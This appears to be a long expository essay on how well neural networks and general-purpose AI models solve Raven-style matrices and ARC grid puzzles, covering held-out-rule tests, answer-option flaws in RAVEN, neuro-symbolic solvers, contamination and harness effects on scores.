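Researchers can have a complete record of the examples a neural network has been trained on, whereas nobody has a record of the tables, puzzles and diagrams a person has seen before taking a matrix test. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often random at the start. During training, the network produces answers to examples, and a procedure adjusts the values to make the right answers more likely. Researchers can leave a rule out of these examples and then test how well the network solves matrices that use it.

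Researchers train a network on one set of matrices, the training data, and measure its accuracy on different matrices, the test data, because a network can memorise answers. Usually one program generates both sets in the same way, so the test matrices are new only in their details. For a harder test, researchers keep a rule, value or combination out of the training data and put it in the test data.

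A person who takes Advanced Set II sees 36 items and doesn't find out which answers were right. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset with 1.2 million training matrices, more than 30,000 times as many, each with its answer. The person has known about shapes, counting and rows since childhood, but a network trained on this dataset has to learn everything from the matrices. A high score on ordinary test data therefore resembles the score of someone who has had an enormous amount of coaching and has done little else.

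Barrett and colleagues gave no average human score because they thought the comparison would mislead. When they informally tried some items on people, those with a lot of experience could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed. Yang and Kunda (2023) remark in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that one would expect such a result from a test of learned skill, not of fluid intelligence.

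### Matrices built from triples

Barrett's team at the AI company DeepMind called the dataset Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). Their program starts each matrix by choosing one to four triples, each consisting of a relation, an object and an attribute. The triple "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get darker or lighter step by step.

The five relations are progression, distribution of three values (which the team called "consistent union"), and OR, XOR and AND, which work as they do in the matRiks package. The objects are shapes and lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number. Some combinations, such as a progression in line type, make no sense, and excluding them leaves 29 usable triples. The program then picks values that fit the triples and draws the cells. Attributes that follow no rule either stay the same or vary at random as a distraction.

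The most successful network in the study was the Wild Relation Network, or WReN. For each of the eight answer options, it takes the option and the eight visible cells, compares these nine pictures in pairs, and combines the comparisons into a score. It then picks the option with the highest score. WReN solved 62.6% of the ordinary test matrices. A standard image-recognition network solved 42.0%, and guessing would give 12.5%.

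Some of WReN's errors probably came from perception. On matrices with a single triple, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. It also did much better on matrices with no distracting variation, solving 78.3% of them.

### Accuracy on held-out matrices

Barrett and colleagues divided their matrices into training and test data in eight ways, called splits. The table shows WReN's accuracy both on new matrices of the kind it had trained on and on the test matrices. The last column gives the best test result among seven later networks listed in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025).

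| Split | What is new in the test matrices | WReN, familiar kind | WReN, test | Best later network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the drawings | 63.0% | 62.6% | 99.1% |
| Interpolation | Shades or sizes between familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 91.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two attributes that never followed rules in the same matrix | 46.7% | 27.2% | 93.7% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Two triples that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 97.7% |
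| Held-out triples | A known relation on an attribute it never governed | 63.4% | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Held-out line type | Line type follows a rule for the first time | 59.5% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| Held-out shape colour | Shape colour follows a rule for the first time | 59.1% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Extrapolation | Shades or sizes outside the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 39.3% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across splits, because some test sets may contain harder matrices. The drop in accuracy from matrices like those in training to the test matrices is a better guide to how well a network generalizes.

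WReN's accuracy barely fell in the neutral split, where only the drawings are new. It fell by about 20 percentage points in the splits with held-out pairs, which correspond to new combinations of known rules, and by 44 points in the split with held-out triples. The held-out triples are new rules if every triple counts as its own rule, but not under Carpenter's taxonomy, because the relations themselves are familiar.

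The two splits with a held-out attribute are harder than they look. In the training matrices for held-out shape colour, the colour of the shapes either stayed the same or varied at random, so the network correctly learned to ignore it. The test matrices required the network to use shape colour, and WReN scored exactly at chance.

Extrapolation produced the largest drop, 52 points, although these matrices would hardly seem new to a person. Their relations, objects and attributes are all familiar, and only the shades or sizes fall outside the earlier range. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network failed to perceive these values properly. Part of the drop also arose because the familiar matrices in this split were easier, with only half as many shades and sizes. Even so, accuracy on the new matrices was 17.2%, which is close to guessing. A new range of values reduced WReN's accuracy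 far more than a new combination of rules did.

The researchers also tried something like teaching WReN the rules, by training it to report which relations, objects and attributes each matrix used as well as to choose an answer. This raised its score from 62.6% to 76.9% on the neutral split and from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs. The score barely changed on held-out triples (from 19.0% to 20.1%) and fell slightly on extrapolation. The labels evidently helped the network recombine what it had learned but not go beyond it.

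The later networks have almost no difficulty with new combinations, but they still do badly when a relation governs an unfamiliar attribute or the values go beyond the familiar range. The last column overstates the overall performance of any single network, because it takes the best result for each split from four different networks. The best single network averaged 58.3% over all eight splits.

Progress on extrapolation has been slow. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) gives 25.9% as the record at the time. It also describes a network that applied rules to new figures almost perfectly, but on much simpler matrices without the distractions of PGM. The network that reached 39.3%, Slot-Abstractor, divides each picture into objects, then works only with the relations between them. This should help a rule carry over to new objects, since the part of the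 network that learns the rule doesn't receive the objects themselves.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, November 2026) still describes this gap as one of the field's central problems. According to the paper, networks that solve nearly all the familiar matrices fall to near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. The finding concerns networks trained specifically on matrices, not general-purpose language and reasoning models.

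### The flaw in RAVEN's answer options

The other widely used dataset, RAVEN, appeared in 2019. It has 70,000 matrices in seven layouts, such as a single figure in the centre of each cell or one figure inside another. Its rules are constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three values. Under the arithmetic rule, for example, the third cell in a row may have as many figures as the first two combined.

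RAVEN's designers made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the right answer. Their aim was to make every option tempting, so that a solver who missed a rule would be left with several candidates. But it also made the right answer recognisable without the grid. Suppose the answer is a small black square. The options might look like this:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
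| 1 | Square | Small | Grey |
| 2 | Triangle | Small | Black |
| 3 | Square | Large | Black |
| 4 | Square | Small | Black |
| 5 | Circle | Small | Black |
| 6 | Square | Small | White |
| 7 | Square | Medium | Black |
| 8 | Pentagon | Small | Black |

Five of the eight options are squares, six are small and six are black. Picking the most common value of each attribute gives a small black square, which is option 4. This works because each wrong option differs from the answer in only one attribute.

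Networks can learn to choose the correct answer without seeing the grid. Yang and Kunda report that networks given only the answer options reached accuracies from just over 70% to more than 90%, and some did better than when they had the whole item. A high score on the original RAVEN therefore doesn't show that a network has found any rule in the grid. In 1981, White and Zammarelli found a similar weakness in many of Raven's own items.

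A corrected version, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, appeared in 2021. It keeps the grids and replaces the options. The program chooses three attributes, picks one alternative value for each, and forms all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With the alternatives circle, large and white, the options for the same answer would be:

- small black square, small white square, large black square, large white square
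- small black circle, small white circle, large black circle, large white circle

Each value now occurs four times, so counting gives no clue. When researchers trained networks on these options alone, their accuracy fell below 20%.

Another team repaired RAVEN with a program that starts with the right answer, then repeatedly picks an existing option and changes an attribute to make a new option. Yang and Kunda point out that the right answer still tends to have more close matches among the options than a wrong answer does. A network could therefore learn over many matrices to favour options with many close matches, a weakness that I-RAVEN doesn't have.

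A solver can score 50% on I-RAVEN without ever understanding one of the three attributes on which the options differ. A solver who works out the other two has only two options left and will guess correctly half the time.

Several networks now solve more than 95% of I-RAVEN when the training and test matrices follow the same rules, but the figures depend heavily on the training procedure. One network solved 98.5% according to its developers, but 70.4% when Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained it with the same procedure as the other networks.

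### Leaving out whole rules

PGM's splits hold out values, attributes, triples and pairs, but none was meant to hold out a relation altogether. Li (2025) held out whole relations from I-RAVEN in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*. In one condition, Li removed every training matrix in which any attribute followed a progression. In the other, Li also removed those with arithmetic, leaving only constants and distributions of three values. Li tested each network once on rules from its training data and once on only the omitted rules.

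Two of the three networks, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, took pictures as input. The third was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Li trained it from scratch on written codes for the position, shape, size, shade and angle of each figure.

| Network | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Progression and arithmetic omitted: familiar rules | Progression and arithmetic omitted: omitted rules |
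|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted rules in every case. Errors in visual recognition can't explain the transformer's drop, because it received the attributes as codes rather than as pictures. The rule it failed to extend to is also the easiest for people after the constant rule. A similar experiment isn't possible with people, because adults have already seen things increase step by step.

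For matrices with a single central figure, the transformer predicted 97% of the individual codes correctly but chose the right option only 45% of the time. One wrong code can be enough to make it choose the wrong option. Li takes this as a sign that the high accuracy on individual codes overstates how well the network reasons. This seems right, because many of the codes are easy to predict without knowing the rule.

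The size of the drop is less certain, because the two tests used different matrices. If progressions are harder for these networks than constants and distributions, some of the drop would occur even without the omission. Training a network on all four rules and testing it on the same progression matrices would show how much. The two picture-based networks also did better on familiar rules when Li omitted two rules instead of one, probably because they had less to learn. Difficulty for a network therefore appears to depend on the whole set of rules it is learning, and a fair comparison has to account for this.

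### Known rules on new attributes

Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested 14 networks on a milder kind of novelty using A-I-RAVEN, a dataset they had introduced in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2024). In the training matrices, one attribute, such as colour, is always constant along a row. In the test matrices, that attribute follows one of the other rules, which appeared in training with other attributes.

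Their own network, PoNG, did best when any one of the four attributes was held out. It solved 80.3% of the matrices when that attribute was colour, 79.3% for position, 73.5% for size and 59.4% for shape, compared with 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN. When two attributes were held out at once, the best result of any network was between 33.5% and 44.7%, depending on the pair.

A solver can ignore one attribute and still answer many items correctly. Suppose the three attributes on which the options differ are a random choice from five. The ignored attribute will be among them 60% of the time, and the solver then has to guess between two options. If it handles everything else perfectly, it will score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. For two ignored attributes, the same reasoning gives 47.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the layouts don't all allow five attributes to vary, but it suggests that these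 results, though they look quite respectable for one attribute, show less transfer of rules than they seem to.

*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) avoided this problem with a simpler task. The solver sees one complete row and has to decide which of two other rows follows the same rule. Every row follows exactly one of 40 rules, and each rule pairs a relation with an attribute, as in "constant shape". The researchers trained four networks on 35 of the rules and tested them on the other five, whose relations and attributes had all appeared in training in other pairings.

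The networks learned to turn each row into a point in a high-dimensional space. For each test problem, the researchers checked which of the two choices lay closer to the example. A network does well if rows with the same rule end up close together and rows with different rules far apart. Training separated rows by rule in this way to some extent even for the five rules that were not in the training data.

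The best network, the Scattering Compositional Learner, uses the same component to look for relations in different attributes. The researchers compared it with 25 people recruited online, who each answered 60 questions from the same pool. People got 27.0% wrong and the network got 26.8% wrong; guessing would give 50%. Across the 13 pairs of rules compared, the network's errors correlated 0.62 with people's errors and 0.90 with the time people took. Progressions were easier than arithmetic or logical rules for both the network and people. The other three networks did worse on arithmetic than on logical rules, whereas people find logical rules hardest.

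This is the best result for a network on anything close to a held-out rule, but it doesn't show that the network and the people had similar abilities. The network had trained on hundreds of thousands of rows, while the people had not trained at all. The same design solved only 23.0% of the matrices in PGM's held-out triples split. Shang and colleagues criticise that split as too easy, because its matrices mix familiar triples with new ones and a network can sometimes rely on the familiar ones. If they are right, the low score must come from PGM's other demands, such as its distracting variation and several rules at once.

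*Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025) went further and changed the rules, the visual concepts and the form of the problem all at once. The networks scored around 30% on two such sets of puzzles, only 5 to 8 percentage points better than guessing. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to a new kind of task, and little of what the networks had learned carried over to it.

### Systems that search a list of rules

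Another approach is to give the program the rules. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which identifies the objects and attributes in each cell, with a reasoning part that works on symbols. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) describes one called PrAE, which uses ready-made templates for the rules. Take the grid whose rows contain 1, 2 and 3 dots, then 2, 3 and 4, then 3, 4 and a gap. A system of this type would proceed roughly as follows:

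1. The neural network estimates the number of dots in each cell, with a probability for each possible number.
2. The reasoning part tries each rule on its list. A constant fails at once. Arithmetic fits the top row (1 + 2 = 3) but not the second. The two rows don't contain the same three values, so a distribution of three values fails too. Only progression fits both.
3. It applies the progression to the bottom row and predicts five dots.
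4. It does the same for the other attributes and picks the option closest to the prediction.

The probabilities matter because the network can misread the cells. If it is 90% sure of each of the six numbers in the two complete rows, the probability that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The system therefore has to weigh other readings too, and the number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of objects.

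Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, found a way to speed this up. Their system, NVSA, represents every value of an attribute by a random list of 512 numbers, each either 1 or −1. To describe an object, it multiplies the lists for its attributes entry by entry. To describe a cell, it adds up its objects:

cell = red × square + blue × triangle.

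The result is similar to the list for "red × square" but not to the one for "red × triangle", so the system doesn't mix up which colour belongs to which shape. The rules also work on lists of numbers, which made the reasoning about a hundred times faster than in earlier systems. NVSA solved 88.1% of the problems in I-RAVEN.

NVSA still had trouble with new objects, and its rules are of little use if the perception network misreads the figures. The standard version of that network could not recognise test objects that combined attribute values never seen together in training. A modified version reached up to 72% accuracy.

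The list of rules also makes the task much easier. A person has to prefer a simple rule to the many complicated ones that also fit the dot grid. A system with four rules never faces this choice, because its designers have excluded all the others. It also can't find a rule missing from the list, just as FAIRAVEN could not find a distribution of two values. Say Eren and colleagues object that in most of these systems the vocabulary of attributes and rules is "declared rather than discovered". The systems often need labels for the attributes or rules as well, so researchers can only use them on datasets that provide them.

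ALANS learns its rules as adjustable operations on numbers. It solved only 27.0% of I-RAVEN in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's comparison. The low score may be due more to the training procedure than to learning the rules, since PrAE, which has its rules built in, scored 19.5% in the same comparison, while its developers reported 77.0%. Say Eren and colleagues' system finds objects without labels and learns yes-or-no relations between them from the right answers alone. They report results competitive with the best earlier systems, with up to 52% fewer adjustable parameters.

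### How much the designers supplied

Kunda (2020), in *AI, visual imagery, and a case study*, argues that programs have solved Raven's test only in the sense that many can take an item and produce the right answer. People are supposed to take the test without having practised it, but every program so far has relied on designers who prepared it for these particular problems. Kunda therefore considers the matrices unsolved as a test of whether a solver can apply what it knows to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

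To make the designers' share visible, Kunda divides a problem-solving program into four components. The problem definition says what counts as a problem and an answer. Input processing turns the marks on the page into something usable. Domain knowledge includes the possible relations between figures, and the strategy is the procedure for reaching an answer. Applied to three of the programs described so far, the scheme gives roughly this picture:

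| Component | FAIRAVEN | NVSA | WReN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Designers | Designers | Designers |
| Input processing | Designers | Learned, using a fixed list of attributes and values | Learned, from cells that designers had separated |
| Domain knowledge | Designers | Designers | Learned, from matrices with a fixed set of relations |
| Strategy | Designers | Designers | Partly learned; designers decided that it should score each option |

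Training has shifted some work from designers to the network, but designers still supply information about the rules. Barrett's team chose the 29 triples, and their program generated more than a million examples of them. Rule labels can also help. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained PoNG to predict each matrix's rules as well as its answer. When it was trained without the rule labels, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 79.7% on I-RAVEN, and from 89.3% to 32.7% on a version with a mesh of lines drawn over the figures.

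One of Kunda's own programs used far less preparation for the test. Its network had been trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary photographs, without any matrices or even line drawings. The program used this network to fill the gap in each grid, then picked the option most like the result. It solved 25 of the 60 Standard items, about as many as an average American eight-year-old and well above the eight or nine expected from guessing. Some items evidently require little more than continuing a visual pattern. But Kunda's team supplied the strategy of filling the gap and comparing the options.

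People also come to the test with long experience, as Kunda agrees. Parents, teachers and earlier tests have taught them what a row is and how multiple choice works. But hardly any of that experience consists of matrices with the answers attached, as the networks' training does. People also adapt what they know to the problem in front of them. Kunda gives the example of a matrix with two empty cells, where a good solver should realise that it needs two answers. WReN could handle such a matrix only if its designers changed the program.

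## General-purpose AI models on unfamiliar matrices and grids

Companies train general-purpose language models to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Multimodal models also accept pictures. Researchers can give a general-purpose model a matrix without first training it on similar ones, which is closer to how people take the test. But few outsiders know exactly what the training data contained, so it is much harder to say what is new to the model than it is for a network trained on matrices.

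### Matrices written as digits

Early language models could not take pictures as input. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu therefore wrote matrices as digits. Here is an invented example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | [1 6 4] | [2 6 9] | [3 6 5] |
| **Middle row** | [4 2 9] | [5 2 5] | [6 2 4] |
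| **Bottom row** | [2 8 5] | [3 8 4] | ? |

The first digit goes up by one, the second stays the same within a row, and the third takes the values 4, 5 and 9 in some order, so the answer is [4 8 9]. Webb and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 did better on such matrices than the university students they tested, both when it chose an answer and when it wrote one. The researchers had invented the format, so the model was unlikely to have seen these items before.

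The digit format removes much of the solver's work. The elements are already identified, and a digit's position shows which digits in the other cells correspond to it. The separated layout in Duncan's experiments helped people in a similar way.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied with altered versions in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). When they moved the empty cell away from the bottom-right corner, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did worse. Replacing the digits with other symbols had no such effect. A model trained to continue text may fill a gap at the end more easily than one in the middle. The models tested in both studies are now several generations old.

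### Pictures and text

A model that fails a picture item may have misread the figures or failed to find the rules. Comparing picture and text versions of the test can help separate these causes. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) made this comparison in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, as part of a set of tests called NeuroCognition. They took 140 picture items from RAVEN, 20 for each layout, and generated 200 text items made of character strings. On the text items, the models either chose from eight options or wrote the missing string.

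The ten models, all from 2025, included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. As a group, they did significantly better on text than on pictures. People showed the opposite pattern, averaging 81% on RAVEN's pictures in an earlier study but solving 43 to 44% of the text items in a pilot with nine people for each answer format.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the trouble with pictures comes from the models, not the task. This is probably right, but the text items were not translations of the picture items, so the two sets could differ in difficulty as well as format. Human scores suggest that the text items were harder, which strengthens the conclusion, though the sample was only nine people. The picture items also came from the original RAVEN, where a solver can often find the answer from the options alone. If any model did this,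 its picture score would overstate how well it found the rules.

The answer format made a large difference for some models.

| Text items solved | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% |

With 200 items and one run per model, chance could easily explain GPT-5's difference but is unlikely to explain Claude's. The table is a poor guide to which model reasons best, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered without first writing out long reasoning. They had reached the output limit when they did write it out. Among four models the researchers tested with and without long reasoning, turning it off raised scores on the multiple-choice text items. The researchers think the wrong options misled the models when they reasoned at length.

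In their written reasoning, the models sometimes described features that were not in the picture. They also sometimes missed a simple rule such as XOR and proposed a more elaborate one, like a symmetry across the whole grid. When writing their own answers, they sometimes found the right rule for each attribute but produced a string that broke the item's logic.

Giving the models hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference in any format. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that the models have trouble with reasoning rather than with identifying which patterns to consider. On the picture items, however, a hint about progressions would also not help a model that had misread the sizes. Teaching people the rules did raise their scores in most of Lösche's experiments, though they still got many items wrong.

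*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between people and models on eight other visual tasks, such as finding a rule that several pictures share or predicting how folded paper will look. Thirty people averaged about 81%. Averaging the published scores over the eight tasks gives 33% for Gemini 2.5, 28% for GPT-4o and 24% for OpenAI's o3. Guessing would give about 23%. People's accuracy fell from over 80% on easy items to about 25% on hard ones, while the models' accuracy stayed between roughly 20% and 45% at every level of difficulty.

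The researchers take the flat scores as a sign that the models lacked the basic visual operations. But a model that mostly guesses will do equally badly at every level, whether it misread the picture or failed to find the rule. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

### Longer rows, more values and uncertain descriptions

*I-RAVEN-X* tests reasoning separately from vision by giving the model every attribute as a number. It keeps I-RAVEN's rules and uses only the layout with one figure per cell, but makes the items harder in four ways:

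- Rows have ten cells instead of three, so an arithmetic rule has more numbers to combine.
- Attributes can take up to 1,000 values instead of about ten.
- Cells can include up to ten extra attributes with random values, which the solver has to ignore.
- The description can be uncertain, giving several possible values with a probability for each.

The first two changes test whether a model can extend a rule to longer rows and larger numbers. The last two imitate imperfect eyesight. The researchers compared two ordinary language models, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4, with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. The table shows the share of items each model solved and, among attributes governed by an arithmetic rule, the share it got right.

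| Model | I-RAVEN, items | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | Ten cells and 1,000 values, items | Ten cells and 1,000 values, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

Whole-item scores make the ordinary models look better than they were. Llama-3 got almost no arithmetic right but still solved 74% of the harder items, because many items can be answered without arithmetic. The reasoning models scored clearly higher on arithmetic.

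Most of the reasoning models' loss in arithmetic came when the rows grew to ten cells and the range to 100 values. Both changed at once, so the results don't show which caused the loss. Widening the range further, from 100 values to 1,000, changed these models' scores by only a few points, but GPT-4's arithmetic score fell from 25.1% to 8.4%.

GPT-4's scores in the table come from asking about each attribute separately, which took 21 prompts per item. When the researchers asked about all the attributes together, using seven prompts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 74.8% on I-RAVEN items and from 73.6% to 27.2% on arithmetic. Like many of the people in Duncan's experiments, it did much better when someone else had divided the problem. The reasoning models received all the attributes in a single prompt.

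The researchers then made the descriptions less reliable for o3-mini, this time at medium effort, and for DeepSeek R1.

| Items with ten cells and 1,000 values | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, no extra attributes | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| One random attribute | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| Ten random attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Right value has probability 0.70 | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Right value has probability 0.51 | 75.6% | 63.0% |
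| Ten random attributes and probability 0.51 | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Random attributes reduced o3-mini's accuracy more, and uncertain values reduced R1's more. Combining the two brought both models close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, a far larger drop than the separate effects would suggest. The right value still had a probability above one half, so a solver could in principle have picked the most likely value each time and treated the item as an ordinary one.

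Arithmetic errors can't explain most of this drop. When the researchers added random attributes as well as the uncertain values, R1's arithmetic accuracy barely changed, from 46.4% to 45.3%, while its score on whole items fell from 63.0% to 23.2%. The researchers suggest that the models could not handle such complicated prompts or could not consider several uncertain possibilities at once. These models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones might solve the same items easily.

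### When test items may be in the training data

I-RAVEN's items and answers are freely available online, so a company that trains a model on text and code from the internet may include them by accident. The model could then give the right answer partly from memory. This goes beyond an ordinary practice effect, because people who retake Raven's test have usually not been told the answers.

A model can't recall the specific answer to a newly generated item. If it does much worse on new items than on equally hard published ones, it has probably memorised some of the published ones. The new items in *I-RAVEN-X* are also meant to be harder, so a lower score on them could have either cause. DeepSeek R1 did slightly better on them than on the published items, so it doesn't seem to have relied much on memory.

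A generator offers much less protection against familiarity with the type of problem. It builds all its items from the same short list of rules, and a model may have been trained on papers that explain those rules or on thousands of similar items. The model would then be like a person who has seen a coaching video but not the test itself.

Some evidence suggests that AI models are already familiar with ARC, a set of grid puzzles. ARC's grids consist of numbers, and its website displays each number as a particular colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), models used the correct colours when nobody had mentioned them. The models had presumably seen ARC material in training, although this doesn't show that they had seen the hidden puzzles used for scoring.

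### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. He wanted each task to be new, so that nobody could prepare by learning a short list of rules. A task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by another input grid. The solver has to produce the matching output cell by cell, with no options to choose from.

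In an invented example, the first input has grey bars two, five and three cells long, and the middle bar turns red in the output. It could turn red because it is in the middle or because it is the longest. In the second pair, the longest bar is on the left and turns red, so the rule must depend on length. The solver then colours the longest bar in the new input red.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes each puzzle as having a different rule, but says the training puzzles contain every concept that the test puzzles need, so an ARC task is usually a new combination of familiar ideas. Vakde trained a small transformer on the puzzles alone for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% of its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

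The ARC Prize Foundation runs an annual contest in which programs solve hidden tasks offline with limited computing power. The best entry in 2025 solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, announced as the winner on 4 December 2026, reached 91.25%, and that four teams passed the contest's 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

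Commercial models, which can use far more computing power, have done slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores from November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |

These scores are also indirect evidence about matrices. Among six of the older models that Haznitrama's team tested, scores on picture matrices correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2. Current models may therefore be much better at picture matrices as well. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99, so current models would still need to be tested on picture matrices directly.

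*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that can search for a rule nobody has listed in advance. The system is built on an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model separately write and test short programs that turn inputs into outputs. In the example with the bars, a program that colours the middle bar red would pass on the first pair but fail on the second, so the model would have to write another. A further step inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

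This is like drawing candidate rules from an urn, as Verguts and colleagues described, except that the model writes the candidates as it goes. BETTERAVEN could use only the five types of rule its designers had given it, while a programming language can express almost any rule. A preference for simple rules is therefore more important, because a program could reproduce every example by storing the outputs one by one and still be useless for the next grid.

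### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes closer to a new kind of task. It consists of simple games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour codes and a set of permitted actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. It divides the work into finding the objects and finding out how actions change them, much as a matrix solver has to identify elements and then induce rules. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that models receive the grid as text, so they don't have to recognise colours in a picture, but they still have to work out which cells form an object.

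The scoring compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public took part, and that the standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for that level.

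Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines the scores that ARC Prize and Faisal report for each harness on non-public games.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
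|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

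The gap between the harnesses seems to come from difficulty keeping track of earlier work. GPT-6 Astra worked out almost all the games when its earlier reasoning remained available. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the standard harness. Its notes in the standard harness recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans, but notes can omit details that matter later. In Carpenter's terms, much of the remaining difficulty was in goal management rather than rule induction.

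With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels. It therefore needed less experience of a game than the typical person who completed it, and didn't succeed by trying everything. But the number of actions doesn't measure how much computation or prior knowledge the model used to choose them.

### New rules or a familiar format

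These results support the view that models can now work out rules that nobody has given them. The contest entries solved hidden tasks offline, so they could not have looked up the answers. In the games, the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Judged by Kunda's standard of how much the designers supplied, the games leave far more to the solver than a matrix with eight options does.

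A sceptic can reply that training has made the format familiar. Companies and contestants have had years to study ARC's public tasks, write similar ones and train models on both, and this preparation plainly accounts for some of the gains. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, that its developers trained from scratch and that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to owe its score to broad knowledge of the world. It still scored higher than the winner of the 2025 contest, though on a different set of tasks.

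The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to support the sceptic. The best model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026, when the format was new, and 7.78% in early July. People solved the same kinds of game at first sight. But the format was hardly new to many of them, because they must have learned about levels, obstacles and keys from other video games.

Familiarity can't fully explain the later rise, because models that already existed did far better with better software around them. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without further training. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran the games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting,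 and kept the better result. They also supplied the strategy of making and testing a model of the game, so they did part of the solver's work.

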